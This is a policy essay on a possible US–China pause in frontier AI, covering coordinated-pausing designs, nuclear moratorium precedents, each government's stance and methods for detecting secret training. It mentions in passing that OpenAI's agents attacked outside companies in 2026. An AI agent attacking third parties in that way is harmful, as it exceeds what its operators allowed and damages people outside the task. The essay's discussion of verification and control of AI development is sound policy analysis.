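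Neither the United States nor China would be exposed while waiting for the alarm, since both would have committed in advance. But the leader could be exposed once the alarm sounds, because its models will usually become dangerous first. If the network halted only the developer whose model had failed, American companies would stop while Chinese companies kept working until their own models failed too. An alarm about one country's model therefore has to stop comparable work in both countries to protect the leader.

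It also matters who can trigger a pause. If the American and Chinese institutes had to agree, either could block one. If each could halt only the companies in its own country, the more honest institute would put its own country at a disadvantage. An international network with authority over both countries avoids both problems, but only if each government obeys decisions it may dislike.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) addresses a similar problem for companies. Under its scheme, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume when they have studied the problem and met agreed safety thresholds. Because the others also pause, the developer that finds a danger does not have to fall behind for having tested its model.

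Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. It could be voluntary and rely on public pressure, the developers could sign an agreement, they could all use the same auditor, or the law could require them to take part. In the voluntary version, the company that reports a danger is exposed until the others respond, and they may not. A signed agreement or a shared auditor reduces that risk, and a law could largely remove it among companies in one country. The scheme would still not cover Chinese companies unless they signed up or their government passed a similar law.

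No such scheme existed in the summer of 2026, so when OpenAI suspended some of its training after its agents' attack, its competitors had no obligation to do the same. Amodei later urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. An earlier agreement could have required this, but negotiators would have had to decide in advance whether an attack that hurt nobody was serious enough to trigger it.

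### Preparing now and deciding later

Under the least demanding design, governments would prepare for a pause without stopping any AI work yet. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue suggests a preliminary framework that the two governments could use to pause later if a "warning shot" made both more willing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to create the option of cooperating later. It recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity for verification together.

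Neither country slows down, so neither gives up any of its lead, but both may have to reveal some secrets. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For example, a detailed map of American data centres would help a saboteur as well as a Chinese inspector. The two governments could reduce this risk by developing and testing verification methods together, and granting access to real sites only once a pause had begun.

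Preparation is most valuable if opinions about the danger change suddenly. A frightening accident might persuade both governments that one country racing alone is far more dangerous than they had thought, as in the variation on Gan's game where a believed offer is enough. They would then need a way to make their offers believable, and they could not invent one in a week. But preparation commits nobody, and a government could study verification for years to avoid a decision.

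| Design | When the offering country is exposed |
|---|---|
| Treaty that binds once the US and China have ratified | Never before agreement, unless it slows down early |
| Companies' pledges that depend on Chinese companies too | Never before agreement |
| Companies' pledges that depend only on American companies | From the American halt until China answers |
| Amodei's first step, outside evaluators | Never, since nobody slows down |
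| Amodei's second step, limits within democracies | From the start, up to the size of the lead |
| Amodei's third step, agreement with China | Never before agreement |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | At the alarm, if only one side has to stop |
| Voluntary coordinated pausing | Between one developer's pause and the others' |
| Preparing now and deciding later | Never, apart from the information it shares |

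### When nuclear powers stopped first

A country that takes a reciprocal step deliberately exposes itself in the hope that its rival will respond in kind. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this several times during the Cold War, with mixed results.

On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to follow. Both countries went ahead with their own tests, and the Soviets resumed that autumn. In August President Eisenhower had offered to stop US tests for a year from 31 October, when talks were due to open in Geneva, on the condition that the Soviet Union stopped as well. After two last Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped.

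The moratorium lasted almost three years without any agreed inspections. By the end of 1959, Eisenhower had weakened it by declaring the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and two days later it did. It had prepared in secret while the talks continued, and it set off dozens of bombs over the next two months, including the largest in history. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962. In March 1962, Kennedy said the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

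This is the best precedent for the objection. The United States took nearly eight months to return to atmospheric testing, and its current lead in AI is only about seven months. Cheating would also be harder to detect in AI, because a secret training run produces no signal comparable to the large nuclear explosions that foreign instruments could detect. But the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal in 1961, so the Soviet head start was not decisive. American AI companies might also restart faster than the weapons laboratories did, since they would have kept their chips running for customers during the pause.

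Kennedy nevertheless took another first step on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He did not wait for a Soviet promise, but he risked very little because the United States had completed a large series of tests the previous year, could detect Soviet atmospheric tests from outside the Soviet Union, and could keep testing underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. France and China did not join, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere a year later, but the three original parties kept to the treaty.

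An equally convenient first step is hard to find for AI. Atmospheric tests were visible from abroad, and a country could give them up without ending its weapons programme. Public releases of AI models are visible too, but a company that stopped releasing models could keep training stronger ones for its own use. A halt to training would matter more, but China could not easily confirm it.

The third example was the fastest. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections, but American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

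Bush could risk Soviet cheating because the United States kept thousands of long-range warheads, and many of the weapons he gave up had lost their purpose when the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe collapsed. The Soviet Union itself dissolved less than three months after his offer. A pause on frontier AI would require the United States to give up progress in the area where it most wants to be ahead, and China is not collapsing.

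The 1963 and 1991 examples suggest that a country's first step should give up little if the other side doesn't reciprocate, and the 1961 example suggests that the country should be ready to resume. An American president could, for instance, delay one large training run for six weeks and announce that it would go ahead on a fixed date unless China delayed a comparable run and gave evidence of it. If China did nothing, the United States would have lost at most six weeks.

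China also has to believe that the run would go ahead. In Gan's game it would, because a country whose rival keeps racing raises its own payoff from 0.6 to 1.0 by racing too. But when Gan uses the risks from his longer simulation, in which a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than rejoin the race. A government that fully accepted pause advocates' view of the danger would therefore find it hardest to make a credible threat to restart.

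### Does the campaign end in a domestic pause?

An objector might accept that a conditional offer is safe and still oppose the campaign for one. American campaigners can pressure Congress but have almost no influence over the Chinese leadership. The objector therefore expects, much as Nora Belrose did in 2023, that even a sincere campaign for a mutual pause will lead to restrictions on American companies and nothing from China.

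Some of what campaigners say supports this prediction. Krueger said he focuses on America because "China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating". That is a reasonable choice if he is right about China, but it puts all his pressure on one side. Senator Sanders asked for a treaty with China and then introduced a freeze that does not depend on one. The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction. In its *AI 2040* scenario, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, but the project has since written that in reality it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

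So far, however, the campaign has not produced a national pause. More than three years after the first open letter, American restraint consists mainly of a voluntary accord, outside evaluators and company pauses that lasted a few weeks. The United States and China have also set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, so the results abroad are about as modest as those at home. This is only weak evidence against Belrose, because a stronger campaign might have led to the domestic pause she expected.

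The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s is a better test, since it was much larger. Its demand for a mutual freeze did not turn into a unilateral one. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg wrote an appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union both to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York for disarmament, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a mutual freeze. President Reagan opposed it, and the United States went on building weapons. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles and to allow inspectors on each other's territory. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for that treaty.

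Congress can also make a domestic law depend on what other countries do. In 1992 it passed a law that would end American nuclear testing after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. A freeze on frontier AI could include a similar clause that would end the freeze if China had not accepted matching limits within, say, three months. This would limit American companies' exposure to those three months.

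Later events partly support the objection. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which lifted the legal ban, but the United States did not resume testing. It had little reason to, since neither country's tests threatened the US arsenal, and a Chinese lead in AI would create far more pressure to restart. Still, a pause can outlast the condition that was supposed to end it. A freeze would be safer if it expired automatically unless Congress renewed it, because ending it would then not require political will.

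The rejoinder is therefore strongest against campaigners who ask for a domestic pause as the first stage of a global one, such as PauseAI, which tells individual countries to stop now. It is much weaker against those who ask Washington to make China an offer. A senator who wants both a freeze and a treaty could answer most of the rejoinder by adding an expiry date to the freeze and making renewal depend on what China has done.

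## Would China agree, and would the United States?

Scott Bessent said that "the Chinese won't pause", predicting Beijing's answer to an offer that his own government had not publicly made. A refusal from Beijing would be good evidence for his prediction. Hostile remarks about American companies are weaker evidence, because governments sometimes sign agreements with rivals they distrust if the terms protect them. The public record from 2026 shows plenty of Chinese distrust, but neither an offer of a mutual pause from either government nor a response to one.

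### Beijing's reply to the American companies

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry accused the heads of American AI companies of spreading talk of threats and provoking confrontation and unfair competition. The Washington Post reported the remark, according to the Russian news site The Insider. The Global Times commentary that called Amodei's plan a Cold War playbook claimed that the companies' real aim was to slow Chinese AI with technological barriers, keep the United States dominant and shut China out of global AI governance.

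China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, complained about export controls in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine of the country's internet regulator. He wrote that some countries use their head start in AI and appeals to national security to deny other countries advanced technology, and he blamed both the Biden and Trump administrations for restricting sales of key chips. The article came out the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so Chen had probably written it earlier, although The Insider presents it as a response to the slowdown call. The quoted passage is about access to technology and does not mention a pause, so it is better evidence of how Chinese security officials interpret American safety arguments in general than of how they responded to that call.

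The Foreign Ministry was replying to private companies, which cannot bind the US government or lift its export controls. Amodei also gave Beijing reasons to object to his plan, since he called China authoritarian, wanted democracies to coordinate among themselves, and hoped to widen the American lead with chip controls. A Chinese official could reject his plan but be interested in an agreement between the two governments, or could oppose any limit on Chinese AI. We can't tell which from the ministry's reply.

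Nicolas Miailhe co-founded a group that brings governments and AI companies together. In a Korea Times opinion article, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, he wrote that the response from Beijing and Chinese labs would show whether the willingness to slow down was "genuinely shared". The ministry's response was discouraging, but Trump rejected the slowdown on the same day, so the Chinese government had no reason to think that an American offer would follow.

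### What China says it wants

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, says that AI should be safe and controllable. It proposes risk testing, sharing information about threats, and a larger role for the United Nations. It also urges countries to build more digital infrastructure and use AI more widely, and it does not propose a halt or a cap on frontier training. An American negotiator could cite the plan as evidence that China accepts the need for safety rules, but not that it would agree to a pause.

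Xi Jinping has since called for human control of AI in several settings. When China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization, he said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the Center for American Progress. In his September talks with Trump, according to China's account, he said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). He raised human control again in Shenzhen in November.

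The phrase "loss of control" could support a pause on systems that nobody knows how to control. It could also mean only that every system needs an off switch, or that the Communist Party should supervise AI companies. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who notes that people in China define the phrase in many ways. Negotiators would therefore have to settle what each side meant before they could tell whether they agreed.

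Some Chinese scientists have been more specific. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in proposing red lines for AI, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Chinese scientists do not make their country's policy, but their support means that a Chinese leader who wanted to limit self-improving AI could do so without adopting an American idea.

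The nearest thing to official Chinese terms is a post that the state broadcaster CCTV published shortly before the September talks. Many observers took it as a signal from the government. CCTV said that before discussing AI, the two countries would have to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies. It singled out Anthropic and asked whether Washington should investigate such companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress also refers to a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

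The condition about American companies may be easier to meet than it sounds. The Center for American Progress points out that the Trump administration already restricts American models more than Chinese ones. The administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, but exempted Chinese models that anyone can download. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. However, the administration has kept its framework for approving models secret, so Beijing cannot check that the rules are as strict as Washington claims.

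### The same objection from the other side

Americans who oppose a pause worry that China would use it to catch up, while Chinese officials may worry that it would prevent China from ever catching up. The Chinese objection is strongest against a pause that freezes each country at its current level, because the United States would keep its lead of about seven months and could go on using the stronger models. A common ceiling at the current American level would remove much of this worry, because Chinese companies could keep training until they reached it.

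A common ceiling would still leave the United States with far more compute than China. Miailhe puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. If the two countries' chips were equally efficient, American companies could run existing models for about five times as many users or tasks during a pause. When the pause ended, they could also train new models faster.

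Export controls add to the problem because they would widen this gap during the pause. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress had forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Strict enforcement could therefore deprive China of up to about 40% of that compute.

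If the controls stayed in place during a pause, China would be agreeing to stop while the United States kept denying it the chips it needed to restart. On 20 November, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His remark gave Beijing further reason to doubt that the next American proposal would be only about safety.

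The United States could reply by offering to relax the controls as China complied, or by giving China access to chips in monitored facilities. MIRI's draft agreement similarly promises its members AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Amodei would keep the controls during negotiations, but he would need to say what China would get at the end of the negotiations. Otherwise, the Global Times could fairly say that under his offer China would give up its best chance of catching up and receive nothing.

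China's handling of the new chip rules suggests that it is still willing to keep a deal with the United States despite its resentment. Its Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended a suspension of its own controls on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted to do. The Straits Times adds that Xi wants stable relations before a major party congress in 2027.

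The trade truce is only a rough guide to a pause, though. It benefits both countries immediately, and each can quickly check customs data to see whether goods are arriving. Even so, Washington complains that China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths to American companies, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Each government already accuses the other of breaking an agreement that is much easier to check than a halt to AI training.

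### Why the country behind might accept

Being behind can also be a reason to want a pause, because a country that expects to fall further behind gains more from stopping the race than one that expects to win. Whether this outweighs the mirror-image objection depends on what Chinese leaders expect to happen without an agreement.

Gan's game from the previous section, with the same values and costs, can show the difference. Gan divided control equally, but suppose the two governments expect one of two other outcomes, with shares invented here for illustration. In the first, a race would leave China with 20% of the control and a pause would leave it with 40%. In the second, a race would leave China with 50% and a pause would leave it with 20%. The table compares a race by both countries with a pause that both keep, first with no risk of catastrophe and then with Gan's figures of a 40% risk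 in a race and 10% in a pause.

| China's share of control | Chance of catastrophe | China's payoff | US payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 20%, pause 40% | None | Race 1.0, pause 2.4 | Race 3.4, pause 3.2 |
| Race 20%, pause 40% | Race 40%, pause 10% | Race 0.3, pause 2.1 | Race 1.7, pause 2.9 |
| Race 50%, pause 20% | None | Race 2.2, pause 1.6 | Race 2.2, pause 4.0 |
| Race 50%, pause 20% | Race 40%, pause 10% | Race 1.0, pause 1.4 | Race 1.0, pause 3.6 |

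If neither government believes in the danger, the one that expects to gain ground by racing would reject the pause. This would be the United States if China is falling behind, and China if it is catching up. If both accept Gan's estimate of the danger, both would prefer the pause in either case, even though China would end up with only a fifth of the control in one of them. This assumes that neither side cheats.

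The Trump administration's statements fit the first row best. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, and Trump calls AI "almost completely good". If they believe what they say, the United States has more reason than China to refuse a mutual pause. But Chinese leaders may be more confident about their chips than Bessent is. Bessent also reported that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, while they try to develop their own. If the Chinese government expected to lose the race soon, it would probably be buying whatever chips it could.

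China's leaders may also have a political reason to want limits. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and that an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank thinks the party believes it can manage Chinese companies and is probably more afraid of an American company rushing out a dangerous model under competitive pressure. This is an American group's inference about Chinese leaders, but it is plausible, particularly since the agents that attacked outside companies in July were American.

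The argument gives Beijing a reason to want American companies to stop, but Beijing might still be unwilling to stop its own. It might most prefer that the United States pause alone. The Chinese government would have to accept limits at home to get limits in America, and nobody has yet tested whether it would. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a technical briefing on the July attack and letting Chinese officials ask questions. If they came away more worried about AI in general, and not just about OpenAI, a mutual pause would look more attractive to them.

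### Washington's refusals

The White House has given little reason to assume that the United States would agree to a pause, though people who say China won't pause usually take American willingness for granted. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). An official who ranks the risks that way may prefer to keep racing even if China offers to stop, since a pause would reduce risks he considers smaller and prevent the United States from extending its lead.

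In September Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown and told the United Nations that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. He repeated this in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI.) He also said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

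On the same trip, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Judging by public statements alone, Trump is a more obvious obstacle to a mutual pause than Xi.

However, Xi risks little by calling for cooperation, especially if he expects Trump to reject anything binding, and the contrast may help China with countries that dislike American dominance. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, which would reduce American influence over the rules. Xi's statements show that the Chinese government is willing to talk about AI safety, but they are weak evidence that it would stop a training run.

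Trump's refusals are also less final than they sound. Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that his officials were discussing guardrails with China in September while he rejected them in public. The administration has begun approving frontier models before release, despite its general dislike of regulation. Still, if the United States would refuse a pause that China had accepted, China's unwillingness cannot be the main reason there is no pause.

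### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks began with the May 2026 summit in Beijing, where Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement the following week, as reported in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent described the goal as a "protocol" that would, in particular, keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The two governments can agree on this fairly easily, because neither wants such groups to have the models and the goal does not limit what either country builds.

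Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the atmosphere would be better if the two sides discussed chip exports in meetings separate from the AI talks. However, China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside talks on tariffs and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Either side could therefore trade concessions on AI safety for concessions on other issues.

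Before that meeting, American officials suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. At the talks in New York on 20 September, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent described the proposal to journalists afterwards (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). The Center for American Progress had urged the American side to ask outright whether China was open to slowing AI development, but the published accounts do not mention anyone doing so.

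Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to create the incident channel and hold another round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Guo described it as an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that China was ready to continue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Two weeks earlier, his ministry had accused American executives of provoking confrontation. The change supports the view that Beijing distinguishes between an American company's plan and an approach from the American government.

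Bessent said that future rounds could cover AI agents that nobody can control, the first item on the official agenda that comes close to the reason people want a pause. On 10 November he said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but it is unclear from press coverage whether officials also held a separate session. According to Veja, the governments had still not settled how the incident channel would work on the day the leaders met.

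The most specific result from Shenzhen concerned weapons, with Bessent saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This broadens a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

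Even if both countries keep this promise, it limits only how their armed forces use AI, and companies can still train stronger systems. Bessent stressed that it had "nothing to do with competition". CCTV had also called for keeping security threats separate from technological rivalry. That separation works for incident alerts and military rules, but it would be hard to apply to a pause, because the two countries are competing in frontier training, which is also the source of the danger.

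Miailhe offers a more hopeful precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 gave countries common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but it set no binding limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported the ozone hole seven weeks later, and a little over two years after that, governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. The AI dialogue could develop similarly after a serious accident. But no great power thought that giving up those chemicals would leave it militarily weaker than its rivals, so the evidence of danger from AI would probably have to be much stronger to have the same effect.

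On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". This was a notable change after months of arguing that regulation would help China. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The phrase could mean a limit on training, but it could equally mean the incident channel. As of early December, the published accounts of the talks contain no proposal from either government to pause or cap frontier development.

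Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Bessent could test his prediction there without proposing a full pause. He could ask whether China would accept the rule that Yao and the other scientists proposed, that no AI system may improve itself without human approval, if the United States accepted it too. He would then have a Chinese answer to cite, and the Chinese government would learn whether Washington was willing to limit its own companies.

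## Could secret cheating be found in time to respond?

An objector could say that China would cheat even if it signed a pause agreement. A pause can withstand cheating only if the other side can detect it and restart its own AI development before the cheater catches up.

Suppose China would need seven months of secret work to reach the level at which American companies had stopped. If the United States found the project after three months and its companies took two more to restart, they would still be ahead. If detection took six months, they would restart a month after China had caught up.

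China would have a similar worry. An American company that cheated would already be ahead, so China would have to discover the cheating before the American lead grew too large to overcome.

### Finding the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things countries could try to verify about AI, including a developer's safety tests and the uses of a finished model. For a pause, inspectors mainly need to know where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using them to train stronger models, and whether anyone is developing ways to train such models with fewer chips.

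New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. It concludes that nobody today could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips because it would be too large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly argues that governments would need only fairly minimal monitoring of a few suppliers.

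This advantage might not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking would become much harder if chip production spread to more companies, or if someone found a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories. The second possibility is speculative.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, is optimistic because AI chips are so expensive. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he notes that a business that buys $10 million of computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to get a large tax saving. Tax records would help less if a government wanted to hide its own purchases.

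The AI Futures Project is optimistic too. In its case for Plan A, it estimates that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. It expects the initial verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

How much the other 1% matters depends on whether the declared projects are still advancing. The project argues that a secret effort using smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. This is a good answer for most of Plan A, when they would be advancing, but during a complete halt even a slow secret project would get closer every month. If China has about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, a hidden 1% of the world total would equal about a fifteenth of China's current capacity.

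Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes teams that would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Inspectors would not need to enter the building if each chip reported its own location, which outsiders could check by measuring how quickly it responded to servers around the world. However, the chips would need better protection against tampering.

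Neither method finds an undeclared data centre. *Is a Pause Enforceable?*, a post announcing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, calls detecting hidden capacity the "determining sub-problem". Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres later.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector can't tell from a full count of a data centre's chips whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to find out, some of which would require more new technology than others.

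In one method, the data centre records everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to check the record. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. The reruns would need a facility that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Another method limits the connections between chips. Training on many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while answering a text question requires much less. Inspectors might allow a group of 128 chips to communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and the inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The inspectors would still need physical access to the chips.

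Engineers could also attach a secure processor to each AI chip to record or restrict its activity. Scher and Thiergart thought one version might take less than two years to design and test, and could then be fitted to existing chips. Measuring electricity use alone is less promising, because a determined government would try to disguise its training.

In November 2024 they judged that most of the methods they had examined needed years of research. Fithian told Nautilus in the autumn of 2026 that the tools were "still being developed" and would probably take some time to become solid. A pause that began soon would have to rely mainly on people inside data centres and companies.

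Giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. These inspectors could probably enforce detailed limits, including a ban on AI systems doing AI research without human direction.

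This is a lot to ask of companies that, according to thezvi, have not given even their own invited evaluators all the access they promised. It could also make cheating easier, because a Chinese inspector who read American code might learn methods that would help a secret Chinese project catch up sooner. Better access could therefore shorten both the time needed to detect cheating and the time available to respond. Automated checks that reported only violations would avoid some of this problem, but they still need work.

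For now, the size of frontier training runs makes secret ones easier to detect. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra over four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at a single site. A government secretly doing the same in a declared data centre would have to pretend for months that the chips were serving customers, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing before the run finished.

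### Why research is harder to check

Cheating will take fewer chips if researchers keep improving their methods. At the threefold yearly saving that MIRI's draft agreement cites, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. An agreement that checked only large data centres would therefore become easier to evade each year.

MIRI has since examined how governments could verify compliance with the research limits its draft proposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures but does not decide which research to ban. The main difficulty is that useful research can require little computing power. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight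 Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model. A secret project would eventually have to test its ideas on more chips, which would make it easier for inspectors to find. Scher therefore favours reviewing the code for any training on monitored chips to see whether it uses new methods. A country that made a discovery in secret could then not apply it in the largest data centres without showing it to inspectors.

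The number of people with the necessary skills is also limited. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for those whose work could matter, and that making the research illegal might reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls this estimate speculative. A reduction that large seems more plausible for companies and universities than for a secret government project, whose researchers would not expect to be prosecuted.

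Those researchers might still reveal what they know. Whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are all available now, and Scher expects them to be the best ways to find secret projects. He suggests using the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower in a secret weapons programme takes a much larger risk than one at a bank, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

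The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors some of the powers they would need to verify an AI pause. They can interview staff at the sites they visit. The convention also lets one member country demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another, which the other country can't refuse, but no country has ever used this power. A similar right in an AI treaty wouldn't shorten detection times much if governments were too cautious to use it.

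AI itself may make secret cheating harder to find. If AI systems can do research without human experts, a secret project will need only chips and a capable model, and fewer people could expose it. For this reason, Scher considers undeclared data centres the greatest difficulty. Monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer objections than monitoring people. He warns that governments could misuse checks on researchers for political repression, as Nora Belrose feared, and he thinks whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk than surveillance of people's work.

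| Method | What it could reveal | Can governments use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips going to undeclared sites | Largely, because there are so few suppliers |
| Physical inspections and cameras | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Yes, if they are given access |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that have moved | Needs better protection against tampering |
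| Limits on connections between chips | Attempts to train across many groups of chips | Needs minor changes and physical access |
| Rerunning a sample of recorded work | False records of chip use | Needs a facility that both sides trust |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Forbidden use of the chips | Needs development |
| Inspectors inside AI companies | Banned research and training | Yes, if companies and governments agree |
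| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects | Yes |
| Automated review of research code | Banned research at declared companies | Similar tools exist, but not for this purpose |

### Stopping the production of training chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a different approach, which they call a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in an opinion article in Mint. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips designed only for inference. People could keep using approved models, but the new chips would be impractical for training stronger ones. Some chips might have a single approved model built into their circuits.

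As the new chips became available, governments would gradually retire the old ones. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training methods improve. They would allow some research on training-capable chips in internationally supervised facilities, where everyone could see the work.

The plan would make inspectors' work easier over time, because they would no longer have to judge what every chip was doing. At the start, though, both countries would still have enough old chips to train frontier models, so governments would have to register most of these chips and monitor their use until they could be retired. The Mint article acknowledges that the pause might not hold without a thorough enough census.

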